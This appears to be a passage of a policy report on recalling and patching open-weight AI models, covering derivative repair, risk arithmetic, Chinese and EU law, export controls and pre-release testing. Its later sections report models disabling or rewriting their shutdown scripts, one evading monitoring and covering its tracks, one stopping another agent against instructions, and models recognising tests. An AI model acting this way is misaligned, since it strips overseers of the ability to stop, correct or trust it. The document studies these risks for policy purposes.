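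An owner who wants to act on a warning may still find that replacing the model is a lot of work. *The problem* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that looks after open-source cloud software, describes a company with 200 machines that each need their own copy of a 130-gigabyte model, so installing a new version means transferring 26 terabytes. The company then has to test whether the new model still does its job, since retraining that removes one fault can change other behaviour. This might take a careful company weeks, and one that is happy with the old model might put it off indefinitely.

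Compression adds another delay. In the SentinelLABS scan, 72 percent of the formats stored each weight in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16. If a developer publishes a correction only at full size, most people running these compressed models must wait for someone to compress it. The scan also suggests that people change models slowly. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, but Qwen2 ranked second, behind Llama, throughout the scan. The Qwen2 label probably includes the later Qwen2.5, which has the same design, but that was also a generation old by then.

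### Why a new version does not repair a derivative

A fine-tuned model is a separate file of weights with no live connection to the original. If Alibaba corrects a Qwen model, every derivative of the old version stays as it was. Repairing a derivative thoroughly means downloading the corrected Qwen, fine-tuning it again on the same data and testing the result. A company that earns money from its derivative may do this, but a student who posted one in 2024 and then graduated probably will not.

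Engineers can sometimes take a shortcut. They subtract the old Qwen weights from the corrected ones, which leaves only the correction, and add that to the derivative:

repaired derivative = derivative + (corrected original − old original)

A developer's correction can be applied to a fine-tuned version of its model only if both versions have exactly the same structure. Even then it may fail, because fine-tuning can change the weights so much that the correction no longer has the same effect. Finding out whether it worked requires testing, and the developer is unlikely to test thousands of models that other people have fine-tuned.

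Adapters are easier to repair. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with the original model, so its user could switch to the corrected original and keep the adapter, although its maker tuned it to the old weights. Distilled models are harder to repair, such as the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. They contain none of R1's weights, so a correction to R1 can't be added to them.

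VibeVoice, for example, uses Qwen2.5 as its language component. According to the model description on Hugging Face, Microsoft trained that component further to produce speech. If Alibaba found a serious fault in Qwen2.5 and published a fix, swapping the fixed version into VibeVoice would erase Microsoft's changes. Microsoft would have to repeat the training and publish the result. The volunteers with backups, the studio with the mirror and the person with the compressed laptop version would then each have to replace their copies, and Alibaba has no contract with any of these parties.

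By March 2026 Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Luong. That count includes adapters, merges, compressed versions and models fine-tuned from other fine-tuned models, so fewer models than that would need their own repair. Many of them probably have hardly any users. But the count leaves out models that were never uploaded, such as any private version made by Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service. Further training can remove a behaviour as well as strengthen it, so each owner would have to check whether their derivative has the original's fault.

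### What a partial recall can achieve

A recall can still be worthwhile because use of open models is much more concentrated than ownership of copies. In the scan by SentinelLABS, 13 percent of the machines accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations, while 36 percent appeared only once. A developer that persuaded the busiest operators to update would therefore achieve far more than a count of copies suggests. Many of those operators are also easier to find. Cloud companies can contact their customers and disable a machine if necessary, which a home internet provider usually cannot do.

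Companies that host open models for others matter most in withdrawing or patching a model. OctoAI listed WizardLM-2 as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to keep replacing the model behind that name with better ones. The generic name would have made WizardLM-2 harder to find for anyone enforcing a recall, but OctoAI could also have switched every customer to a corrected version without asking them to do anything, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Some open-weight use goes through hosts like OctoAI rather than copies that users run themselves, and a dozen such companies could correct a large share of it in a day if they agreed to.

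If Hugging Face and Ollama made the corrected version the default download under the familiar name, new users would get the fix even if they had never heard of the fault, and so would automated systems that always fetch the latest file. But careful engineers often set their systems to use one exact version, so that nothing changes unexpectedly. Those systems would keep running the faulty model until somebody changed the setting.

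Models also fall out of use as they get older, and this eventually seems to have happened to WizardLM-2 on OpenRouter. But 31 months is a long time to wait if a model is dangerous.

A developer cannot recall published weights on its own if recall means ending all use, but it may still be able to correct most use. The value of this depends on the kind of harm, as a simple calculation shows.

### An example with assumed numbers

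Suppose 100,000 copies of a faulty model are running. The developer hosts 40,000 of them and fixes them all. Owners of the other 60,000 update 70 percent of theirs, which leaves 18,000 faulty copies. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

If every copy does the same small amount of harm each day, as a sycophantic chatbot might, total harm falls by 82 percent, which most people would call a successful recall.

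Suppose instead that each faulty copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe among n copies is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is nearly 100 percent with 100,000 copies and still about 83 percent with 18,000. The table shows how the result changes with the share of downloaded copies that owners update.

| Downloaded copies updated | Faulty copies left | Fall in average harm | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
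|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 40% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 18,000 | 82% | 83% |
| 90% | 6,000 | 94% | 45% |
| 99% | 600 | 99.4% | 6% |

If the developer had hosted all 100,000 copies, a fix that worked would have reduced the chance to zero.

The 83 percent looks discouraging mainly because the example starts with a high total risk. At 1 in 10,000 per copy, 100,000 copies would cause ten catastrophes on average, and the recall reduces that to 1.8, which is still more than one. If the chance were 1 in 10 million per copy, the same recall would reduce the overall risk from about 1 percent to 0.18 percent, also a fall of 82 percent. When the total risk is small to begin with, a partial recall is therefore nearly as good at preventing rare catastrophes as at reducing everyday harm.

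The assumption of independence is also doubtful. All the copies have the same or nearly the same weights, so whatever sets off the fault in one may set it off in others. In the extreme case, a single event, such as a particular date or a widely shared file, triggers every copy at once. If that event has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 both before and after the recall. The recall reduces only the number of copies that fail together, from 100,000 to 18,000. Catastrophes would then be much less likely than in the table, but each would be much larger. Reality is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. SentinelLABS makes a similar point about security flaws. Nearly half the machines in its scan used the same compressed format, so a flaw in that format could affect them all at once.

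The calculation also treats all copies as equally dangerous. About 48 percent of the machines in the scan had models that could call tools, meaning they could run code or operate other software, and about 5,000 machines were both highly capable and online 87 percent of the time. One of those could do more damage than a hundred laptops used only at weekends. If conscientious owners are the ones who update, the recall will have removed less than 82 percent of the danger, because a disproportionate number of the remaining 18,000 copies will have no monitoring or guardrails. It will have removed more than 82 percent if the remaining copies are mostly forgotten files on idle machines.

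Many owners who had ignored the warning would switch the model off after a widely reported catastrophe. This would make a second catastrophe less likely but would not prevent the first.

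## What governments can order before and after a release

A government can order people to stop using a faulty model, at least within its own borders, whereas a developer can only ask. China could use this authority over the companies that publish models and the cloud providers, websites and public agencies that hold copies. So far, though, Chinese law mostly regulates AI services, and the newest Chinese controls on models apply before release.

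### Chinese duties when a model misbehaves

China's main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies brought them into force in August 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content in its service must promptly stop generating and spreading it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the content to the authorities. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. An earlier draft gave providers three months to retrain a model, but the final version sets no deadline.

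Chinese law has included a kind of duty to patch since 2023. But the duty applies when a model produces illegal content, and a model that rewrites a shutdown script hasn't done that in the usual sense. Webster considers China's rules for domestically hosted services unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. A regulator could probably stretch the Measures to cover a dangerous malfunction, because they also require providers to keep their services safe and stable, but the drafters evidently had speech in mind.

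The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to that public, so a laboratory that only uploads weights appears to have no duty under them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also run hosted services, which regulators can order them to correct. The Measures do not require these companies to publish the same correction for people who downloaded the weights.

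The duty to correct faults falls on whoever runs the service, so it can also apply to derivative models. If a startup in Chengdu fine-tunes a Qwen model and offers it as a public chatbot, the startup has to correct any faults, even those that came from Alibaba. A Chinese hospital that uses the same model only among its own staff has no such duty.

China's Cybersecurity Law comes closer to imposing a duty to warn. A company that finds a security flaw in its network product must act to remedy it, tell its users and report it to the authorities. A lawyer could argue that a file of weights is a network product and that a model's tampering with shutdown scripts is a security flaw. But lawmakers passed the law in 2016 with conventional software and devices in mind. Amendments in force since January 2026 added an article on AI, which commits the state to better risk monitoring and safety supervision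 but creates no power to recall a model.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese technical bodies published in September 2025 under CAC's guidance, addresses open models more directly. It warns that faults in a base model can spread to the models people build on it, and that open release can help criminals train harmful versions. Both risks matter for recall, but the Framework is non-binding, so a regulator cannot punish a company merely for ignoring it.

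### The European Union's recall power

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission can evaluate the model and discuss the problem with the provider. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

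The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models only four months ago, on 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 all came out before August 2025.

The Commission's powers also cover models whose weights have been published. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Chinese developer of such a model must also appoint a representative in the EU. It is less certain whether the Commission could collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

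The Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure *aiming* to get the system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. It has no separate definition for models, but if the same idea applies, DeepSeek could arguably comply by deleting its files, warning users and offering a replacement, even while thousands of copies kept running.

National authorities in the EU have a separate power to make companies withdraw or recall AI systems that present a risk. They could use it against a German software firm that had built R1 into its product, but not against a hobbyist, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission also can't send an Article 93 request to the makers of most derivatives. Its guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification took more than about a third of the original's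 training compute, and hardly any fine-tuning takes that much.

### What Announcement No. 48 already requires

China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026 (商务部, 2026). It contains a proposal and imposes a duty that took effect the same day.

The proposed revision of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. None of this applies until the ministries adopt the revision.

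In the meantime, companies must register on the commerce ministry's website before they export any technology on the draft list. The duty covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign company take control of its owner. It also covers exports already under way on 16 October. Putting a model online under an MIT licence gives everyone abroad permission to use it, so it plausibly counts as licensing. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether the duty applies.

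Under registration, a company tells the ministry what it is about to export but does not have to wait for a decision on whether the export is safe. Registration therefore differs from a licence, as Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out.

The registration form is poorly suited to open releases because it requires the technology's recipient, destination country, intended use and price. Almost anyone, anywhere, can download weights from Hugging Face for free and use them for almost any purpose. The ministry will get a list of which Chinese companies published which models, but not a list of who holds copies, which a recall would need far more.

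DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed the overseas registration by 23 October, a week after the announcement, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had recently released and some it had not yet released. The founder of a startup with business customers abroad told the agency that small companies had held back because they had to guess where the legal limits were. If that is typical, the registration requirement could lead to more open releases, because registered companies have less reason to worry that officials will object later.

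### Which models the draft would restrict

The draft would restrict any model that meets at least one of three tests, according to Token Runner:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *模型参数越来越大 国产算力如何适配？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. Both exceed the limit on size alone, regardless of how much computing went into them or how they rank. The ministry has not named any models it thinks the list would cover.

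The compute test is probably much harder to meet. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Large models like Kimi K2 use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Moonshot reported that K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a thirtieth of the Chinese limit. Even a model that used 100 billion weights per token would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, several times what Chinese developers have reported using. For now, then, size and rank seem likely to decide most cases.

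The rank test could also cover a small model if it were good enough, but a model's coverage could change with its rank. A model ranked ninth in March might be fourteenth by June, and its developer could then export it without a licence if it met neither of the other tests. People could also dispute which evaluations count as mainstream.

None of the three tests measures whether a model does what its developers intended, so the list would include a two-trillion-parameter model that behaved perfectly and omit a smaller one outside the top ten that rewrote its shutdown script every time. The draft does address some dangerous abilities, but these have more to do with misuse and national security than with misalignment. It would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities and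 some advanced agent systems, such as those that can run at least 60 agents at once.

Officials could change this without a new law. The catalogue, 商务部's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023), lists protecting people's health or safety among the grounds for banning an export. If the ministries wanted to add a fourth test, a model with a known tendency to resist shutdown would seem to fit that ground.

### Automatic licences for open releases

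Even a restricted model would be easy to release openly under the draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences and similar relief, so a company could export almost as soon as it had filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers.

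The table shows how the draft would treat a restricted model, depending on how it reached users abroad.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence needed |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | No licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | No licence needed |
| Newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
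| Other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

An ordinary licence takes much longer. China's existing regulations give officials 30 working days to review an application and another 15 after the company signs a contract.

The result is odd if the purpose is to keep control of a dangerous model. Alibaba would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a single bank's servers in Jakarta, where it would know who had the copy, but only an automatic licence to release the same weights to everyone, including that bank. The spokesperson mentioned the risk of losing control of AI technology, and said the risk was relatively controllable on a company's own cloud abroad. But the ministry also said it wanted to support open-source development, and it seems to have put that aim first for open releases.

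The exemption for hosted services makes more sense from the point of view of recall, because a provider can still withdraw a hosted model. By contrast, the American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 did cover a hosted model. The American government claimed that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, a claim that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as new. China's draft covers the transfer of weights but makes the most irreversible kind of transfer nearly automatic.

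The licence could still matter because a company has to apply before publishing, which gives officials a chance to object. "Automatic" describes how officials promise to treat applications, but they might still be able to delay one. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the proposal as Beijing continuing to let models leave the country while making clear that it could stop them.

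But once a model's weights are online, the exclusion for public technology means that officials can no longer use the catalogue to control copies abroad. They could hold back Qwen3.8's weights if Alibaba had not yet published them, but it is too late for Kimi K3. Cheung and Wang note that Moonshot uploaded K3's full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

The rules might even hinder repairs, because a corrected version of a restricted model is a new set of weights. Its developer might have to register it now, and get a licence for it later, before publishing the fix. Officials could read the exclusion for public technology broadly enough to cover small corrections, and an automatic licence should not take long in any case. Still, explicitly exempting safety patches in the final catalogue would be sensible.

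### Stricter ideas

The October draft is milder than some of the ideas Chinese officials and scholars discussed earlier in the year. In June and early July, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that officials were considering limits on both closed and more open models. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who can invest in Chinese AI startups. It was unclear whether any limits would take effect, and two of the sources said they might apply only to future models.

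Chinese authorities were worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model good at exploiting software flaws, against China. This worry is another reason to think misalignment was not the main subject of the talks. Moonshot still published Kimi K3 later in July, although Reuters did not list the company among the participants in the talks.

Some legal scholars have proposed stricter checks than an automatic licence. In May, the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers there. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file information with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. The most sensitive technology would normally stay closed or be opened only to a limited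 extent under strict control. The October draft borrows the idea of treating some models more strictly than others, but drops the security assessment for open releases, at least in what the ministry has announced.

Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover a great many models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging by Concordia AI's tests. Regulators would have to decide how much help a model must provide to be put on the list.

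A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for Chinese security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has it, also has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for attackers but weaker for misalignment. A model with a hidden fault can cause harm even if no enemy has the computing power to misuse it, because ordinary customers, including Chinese banks and ministries, will run it for their own purposes.

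Chinese proposals for tiers therefore sort models mainly by capability. Capability is easier to write into law than a test for misalignment, and sorting by it offers some protection against misaligned models, since a fault in a highly capable model can do more damage. A regulator that wanted to stop misaligned models in particular would need evidence about their behaviour before release, which Announcement No. 48 does not require. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 provides for testing and stricter review of its strongest models, but that is the company's own rule.

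The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty continues until one takes effect. The ministries asked for comments on the 2023 edition at the end of 2022 and adopted it almost a year later. They proposed a smaller change, mostly about battery technology, in January 2025 and adopted it that July. At a similar pace, the final version would arrive between spring and autumn 2027, and developers will probably release more large models before then under the registration duty alone.

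### A hypothetical order to withdraw one model

Suppose Alibaba publishes a model called Qwen-X, and several companies later catch it disabling the software that monitors it. CAC concludes that the fault is serious and orders everyone to stop using the model. The order might have a weak legal basis, but Chinese technology companies rarely fight their regulator in court, and a phone call might be enough to make them comply.

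Alibaba would switch off its own hosted version within hours, or replace it with an older model. Other Chinese cloud companies that sell access to Qwen-X could do the same. They would have more trouble with customers who had rented machines and installed the model themselves, because a cloud company does not necessarily know what its customers are running. It could search for the model's files, if its contracts and the law allowed, or write to every customer who had rented enough chips to run Qwen-X.

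CAC would have an advantage over Alibaba because companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public generally have to file them with the regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should also build only on base models already on file. CAC could therefore list many of the public services that use Qwen-X, including derivatives under other names. The list would not include private uses inside hospitals and factories. Ministries and local governments would get the order from above, but someone would still have to visit the machines that are not connected to the internet.

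Chinese model repositories would come next. Alibaba could remove the official files from ModelScope at once. It could find exact re-uploads by their digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from a file's contents. A compressed or fine-tuned version has a different fingerprint, so staff would have to rely on names, descriptions and perhaps behavioral tests. They could delete too little, but an order from Beijing would probably push them to delete too much, taking down every Qwen derivative whose origin was unclear.

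Hugging Face is an American company and does not take orders from CAC. Alibaba could delete Qwen-X only from its own account there, and under an Apache 2.0 licence other people could keep their copies online. Hugging Face could still choose to remove those copies or attach a warning to them.

Hugging Face's decision on whether to remove Qwen-X would depend on whether it believed the stated reason for the withdrawal order. An unexplained order might look like an attempt to censor the model's answers about Tiananmen. If Alibaba published the tests that exposed the fault, researchers elsewhere could run them on their own copies and confirm it. That would probably persuade Hugging Face more than the order itself.

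Foreign governments could help, but each would decide for itself whether to do so. The European Commission could send Alibaba an Article 93 request and warn companies that host Qwen-X in Europe. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions a channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026 to communicate about advanced AI incidents. Chinese officials could use the channel to explain the problem before it became public. American officials could then pass the warning on to cloud companies, which could choose whether to act on it.

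A Chinese order to recall Qwen-X would have no legal force over a copy on a company's servers in Ohio or a laptop in Nairobi. Owners who heard about the order might switch to another model, but other people would download Qwen-X from a mirror before it disappeared, as people did with WizardLM-2. In the first few days, the order might therefore increase the number of copies outside China.

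## Whether testing finds misalignment before release

A developer doesn't need to recall a model if it finds the fault before publishing the weights. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra in time and cancelled the model before launch. Two Chinese safety groups have since published long assessments of models that DeepSeek had already released. The groups found that the models often disabled software meant to shut them down.

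### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to assess V4 Pro 0813, the August 2026 version of its flagship model. They agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI still had some reason to be lenient, because DeepSeek chose the assessor and decides whether to pay for another assessment. But the published results include some that are awkward for DeepSeek.

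Concordia AI had only black-box access, through an API. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, of which 16 test the model's abilities, 13 its behaviour and 7 its resistance to attack. They span five areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails and compared it with the April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. It also searched the logs for signs that the model had recognised a test or found a way to cheat.

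V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It had only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period, and its attempts at manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. Its safety had improved substantially since April. However, when testers adapted their attacks to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the area.

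*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the shutdown test, in which the model worked on a computer that held a script for switching it off once its task was done. The model disabled the script in 40 percent of the relevant runs without guardrails and 12 percent with them. In one run without guardrails, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. The 40 percent figure is more relevant to downloaded copies, which come without DeepSeek's guardrails.

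Both figures come from a scenario that testers built to see whether the model would resist, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Most people who use V4 Pro never give it access to a script that can switch it off. Faisal also notes that the public summary does not give the number of runs, which affects how precise the percentages are. The smallest number of runs per condition that gives exactly 40 and 12 percent is 25, with the model resisting in ten runs without guardrails and three with them. The 95 percent confidence intervals would then be about 23 to 59 percent without guardrails and 4 to 30 percent with them, which overlap. With 250 runs per condition, they would narrow to about 34 to 46 percent and 9 to 17 percent.

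### A report 104 days after the release

DeepSeek put the V4 Pro weights on Hugging Face under an MIT licence on 13 August, according to the model page from NVIDIA (2026). Concordia AI's report came out on 25 November, so people could download the model for 104 days before they could read the assessment.

DeepSeek may have run similar tests itself before August, but the outside assessment came too late to affect the decision to publish. By contrast, two safety firms tested Tencent's Hy4 model before its release in November, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

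DeepSeek's API customers may have stopped using V4 Pro by the time the report appeared. According to Beam AI, DeepSeek planned to redirect all V4 Pro API requests to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, from 14 September. If it did, those customers switched models automatically, while people who had downloaded V4 Pro still had their copies.

The newer model had a similar fault. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations in October. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. The 39 and 40 percent figures are probably close by coincidence, since the models and scenarios were different, but their similarity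 is at least some reassurance that payment did not make Concordia AI treat its client leniently.

Fangcun worked much faster than Concordia AI, and its results were public about ten days after V4.1 Flash-1017 was released on 17 October. Even so, the model was the most used on OpenRouter in its first week, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens.

The shutdown results are good evidence that serious-looking faults become public after release, but not that earlier testing would have missed them. Researchers have used shutdown tests since at least 2025, and DeepSeek could have commissioned one for V4 Pro in July.

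### Self-preservation or confusing instructions

A model may rewrite its own shutdown script because it has two conflicting instructions and cannot tell which matters more. A 2025 experiment, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested this explanation for behavior that looks like self-preservation.

The researchers used a scenario from Palisade Research, a group that studies whether AI systems stay under human control. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed would lose its chance to submit anything. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model made the next request immediately.

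| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The 7 percent is less alarming than it looks, because it includes runs in which the model tried to save its work or submit early. Some of the resistance was real, though, since even after the advance warning the model sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission that let it run. When shutdown was the clear priority, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

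The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, although they did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. Palisade had also tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

A reader who commented on the experiment objected that a capable model may work out that it should avoid shutdown even if nobody trained it to value survival, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. A firm instruction can override that reasoning today without removing it, and the reader expected the reasoning to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the experiment's researchers replied that the results supported only a narrow version of this, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task. The reader answered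 that this was the kind of reasoning to worry about, since a model could apply it to many other tasks.

They agreed on most of the facts and disagreed mainly about what those facts imply for stronger models, a question that an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot settle.

Unclear instructions would explain Fangcun's results quite well. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Fangcun's test also involved maths questions and a shutdown script that the model could edit. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the rate of resistance fell from 39 percent to about 2 percent.

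V4 Pro is harder to explain this way. If Faisal's description is right, the script was supposed to run only after the task was finished, and Gemini always complied when shutdown came after its task. V4 Pro may have treated the task as unfinished, since it kept working in the published example. It may also have been imitating something in its training data. Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers suggested this as one explanation when they found models protecting *other* models from shutdown. Human writing contains many examples of people protecting each other, and a model could pick up the pattern without any goal of its own.

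The cause matters for recall because it affects how hard the fault is to patch. If the problem is an unclear instruction, a hospital that runs V4 Pro could add a sentence to its system prompt saying that shutdown takes priority. The hospital would not need new weights, but somebody would still have to tell it about the problem. If the model has a more general tendency to avoid shutdown, the developer would probably have to retrain it, and every owner would have to install the new weights.

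Google DeepMind's team described the behaviour as a risk of accidents, not as misalignment, because the model was not pursuing an agenda of its own. If misalignment includes any behaviour developers did not intend, it covers both explanations. Clear instructions do not always prevent unintended behaviour. During one long task in Fangcun's tests, V4.1 Flash stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it.

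### When a model recognises the test

Concordia AI found signs that V4 Pro recognised the test in 80 percent of the shutdown runs without guardrails, according to Faisal. The test could therefore understate or overstate how badly the model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.

Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle in 33 percent of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and in 89 percent of the much smaller number of non-compliant runs with one. A model that treats the scenario as a puzzle might resist because it has recognised a test, but comply when a real administrator tries to turn it off. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes act out the misbehaviour that researchers seem to be looking for. If V4 Pro was doing this, 40 percent is too high an estimate for real use.

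Testers cannot fix the problem by telling the model that the situation is real. In the experiments on sycophancy towards researchers, models that were told they were talking to real users still estimated a 15 to 55 percent chance that they were being tested. Without a system prompt, their estimates were about as high or higher.

A model's recognition of a test can also leave traces in its internal activity, even if the model never mentions the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the internal activity of six models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly more than 70 percent of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The result shows that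 the models hold information about whether they are in a test, but not that they use it to decide how to behave.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar internal distinction and warns that current deception tests may be especially easy for models to recognize as artificial. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

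More realistic tests would help up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compared tests by Britain's AI Security Institute with records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The comparison let researchers separate signs of a test in the surroundings, such as odd file names, from signs in the task itself. Testers can make the surroundings more convincing, but the task is harder to disguise because many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work, such as running a power grid, that people probably do not yet give to models. Being assigned such work is therefore good evidence of a test.

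*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why behavioural tests may fail altogether. Suppose that one model always behaves well, while another behaves well only when it detects some sign of a test. If every test contains such a sign, both models pass. The effect of a pass on the odds that a model is sound is

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a sound model passes ÷ chance that a faulty model passes)

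A sound model and a faulty one that always behaves well during tests are both certain to pass, so the odds that a model is faulty stay the same however many tests it passes. The faulty model might be scheming, or it might have learned some quirk of test prompts by accident, and nobody could tell which from its answers alone.

Real models are unlikely to recognise every test. If a faulty model mistook 5 percent of tests for real use and misbehaved in those, 100 independent tests would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. But tests that the same people write in the same style are not fully independent, because a clue that reveals one test to the model may also reveal the others. V4 Pro, at least, does not seem to hide its faults from testers, since it disabled the script in 40 percent of test runs.

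### Rare faults, long tasks and altered copies

Testing can also miss faults simply because the sample is too small. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, by a standard statistical rule. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore said that a larger sample might reveal some resistance even with their clearest instructions.

Popular models perform far more tasks than any tester can run. Assuming that the average task on OpenRouter used 100,000 tokens, V4.1 Flash-1017 would have carried out about 336 million tasks in its first week there, and a fault that appeared in one task in a million would have appeared about 336 times. A tester would need roughly three million runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that fault at least once. If the fault appeared only in response to a particular phrase or date, even that many runs would miss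 it unless one happened to include that phrase or date.

Long tasks take a lot of work to test, and the model's faults in them are easy to overlook. Blanco describes a Fangcun test in which V4.1 Flash changed a setting to avoid monitoring and later changed it back. Someone who checked only the state of the computer at the end would have found nothing wrong. Fangcun noticed the change because it looked at what the model did along the way, which takes much more effort when a task has hundreds of steps.

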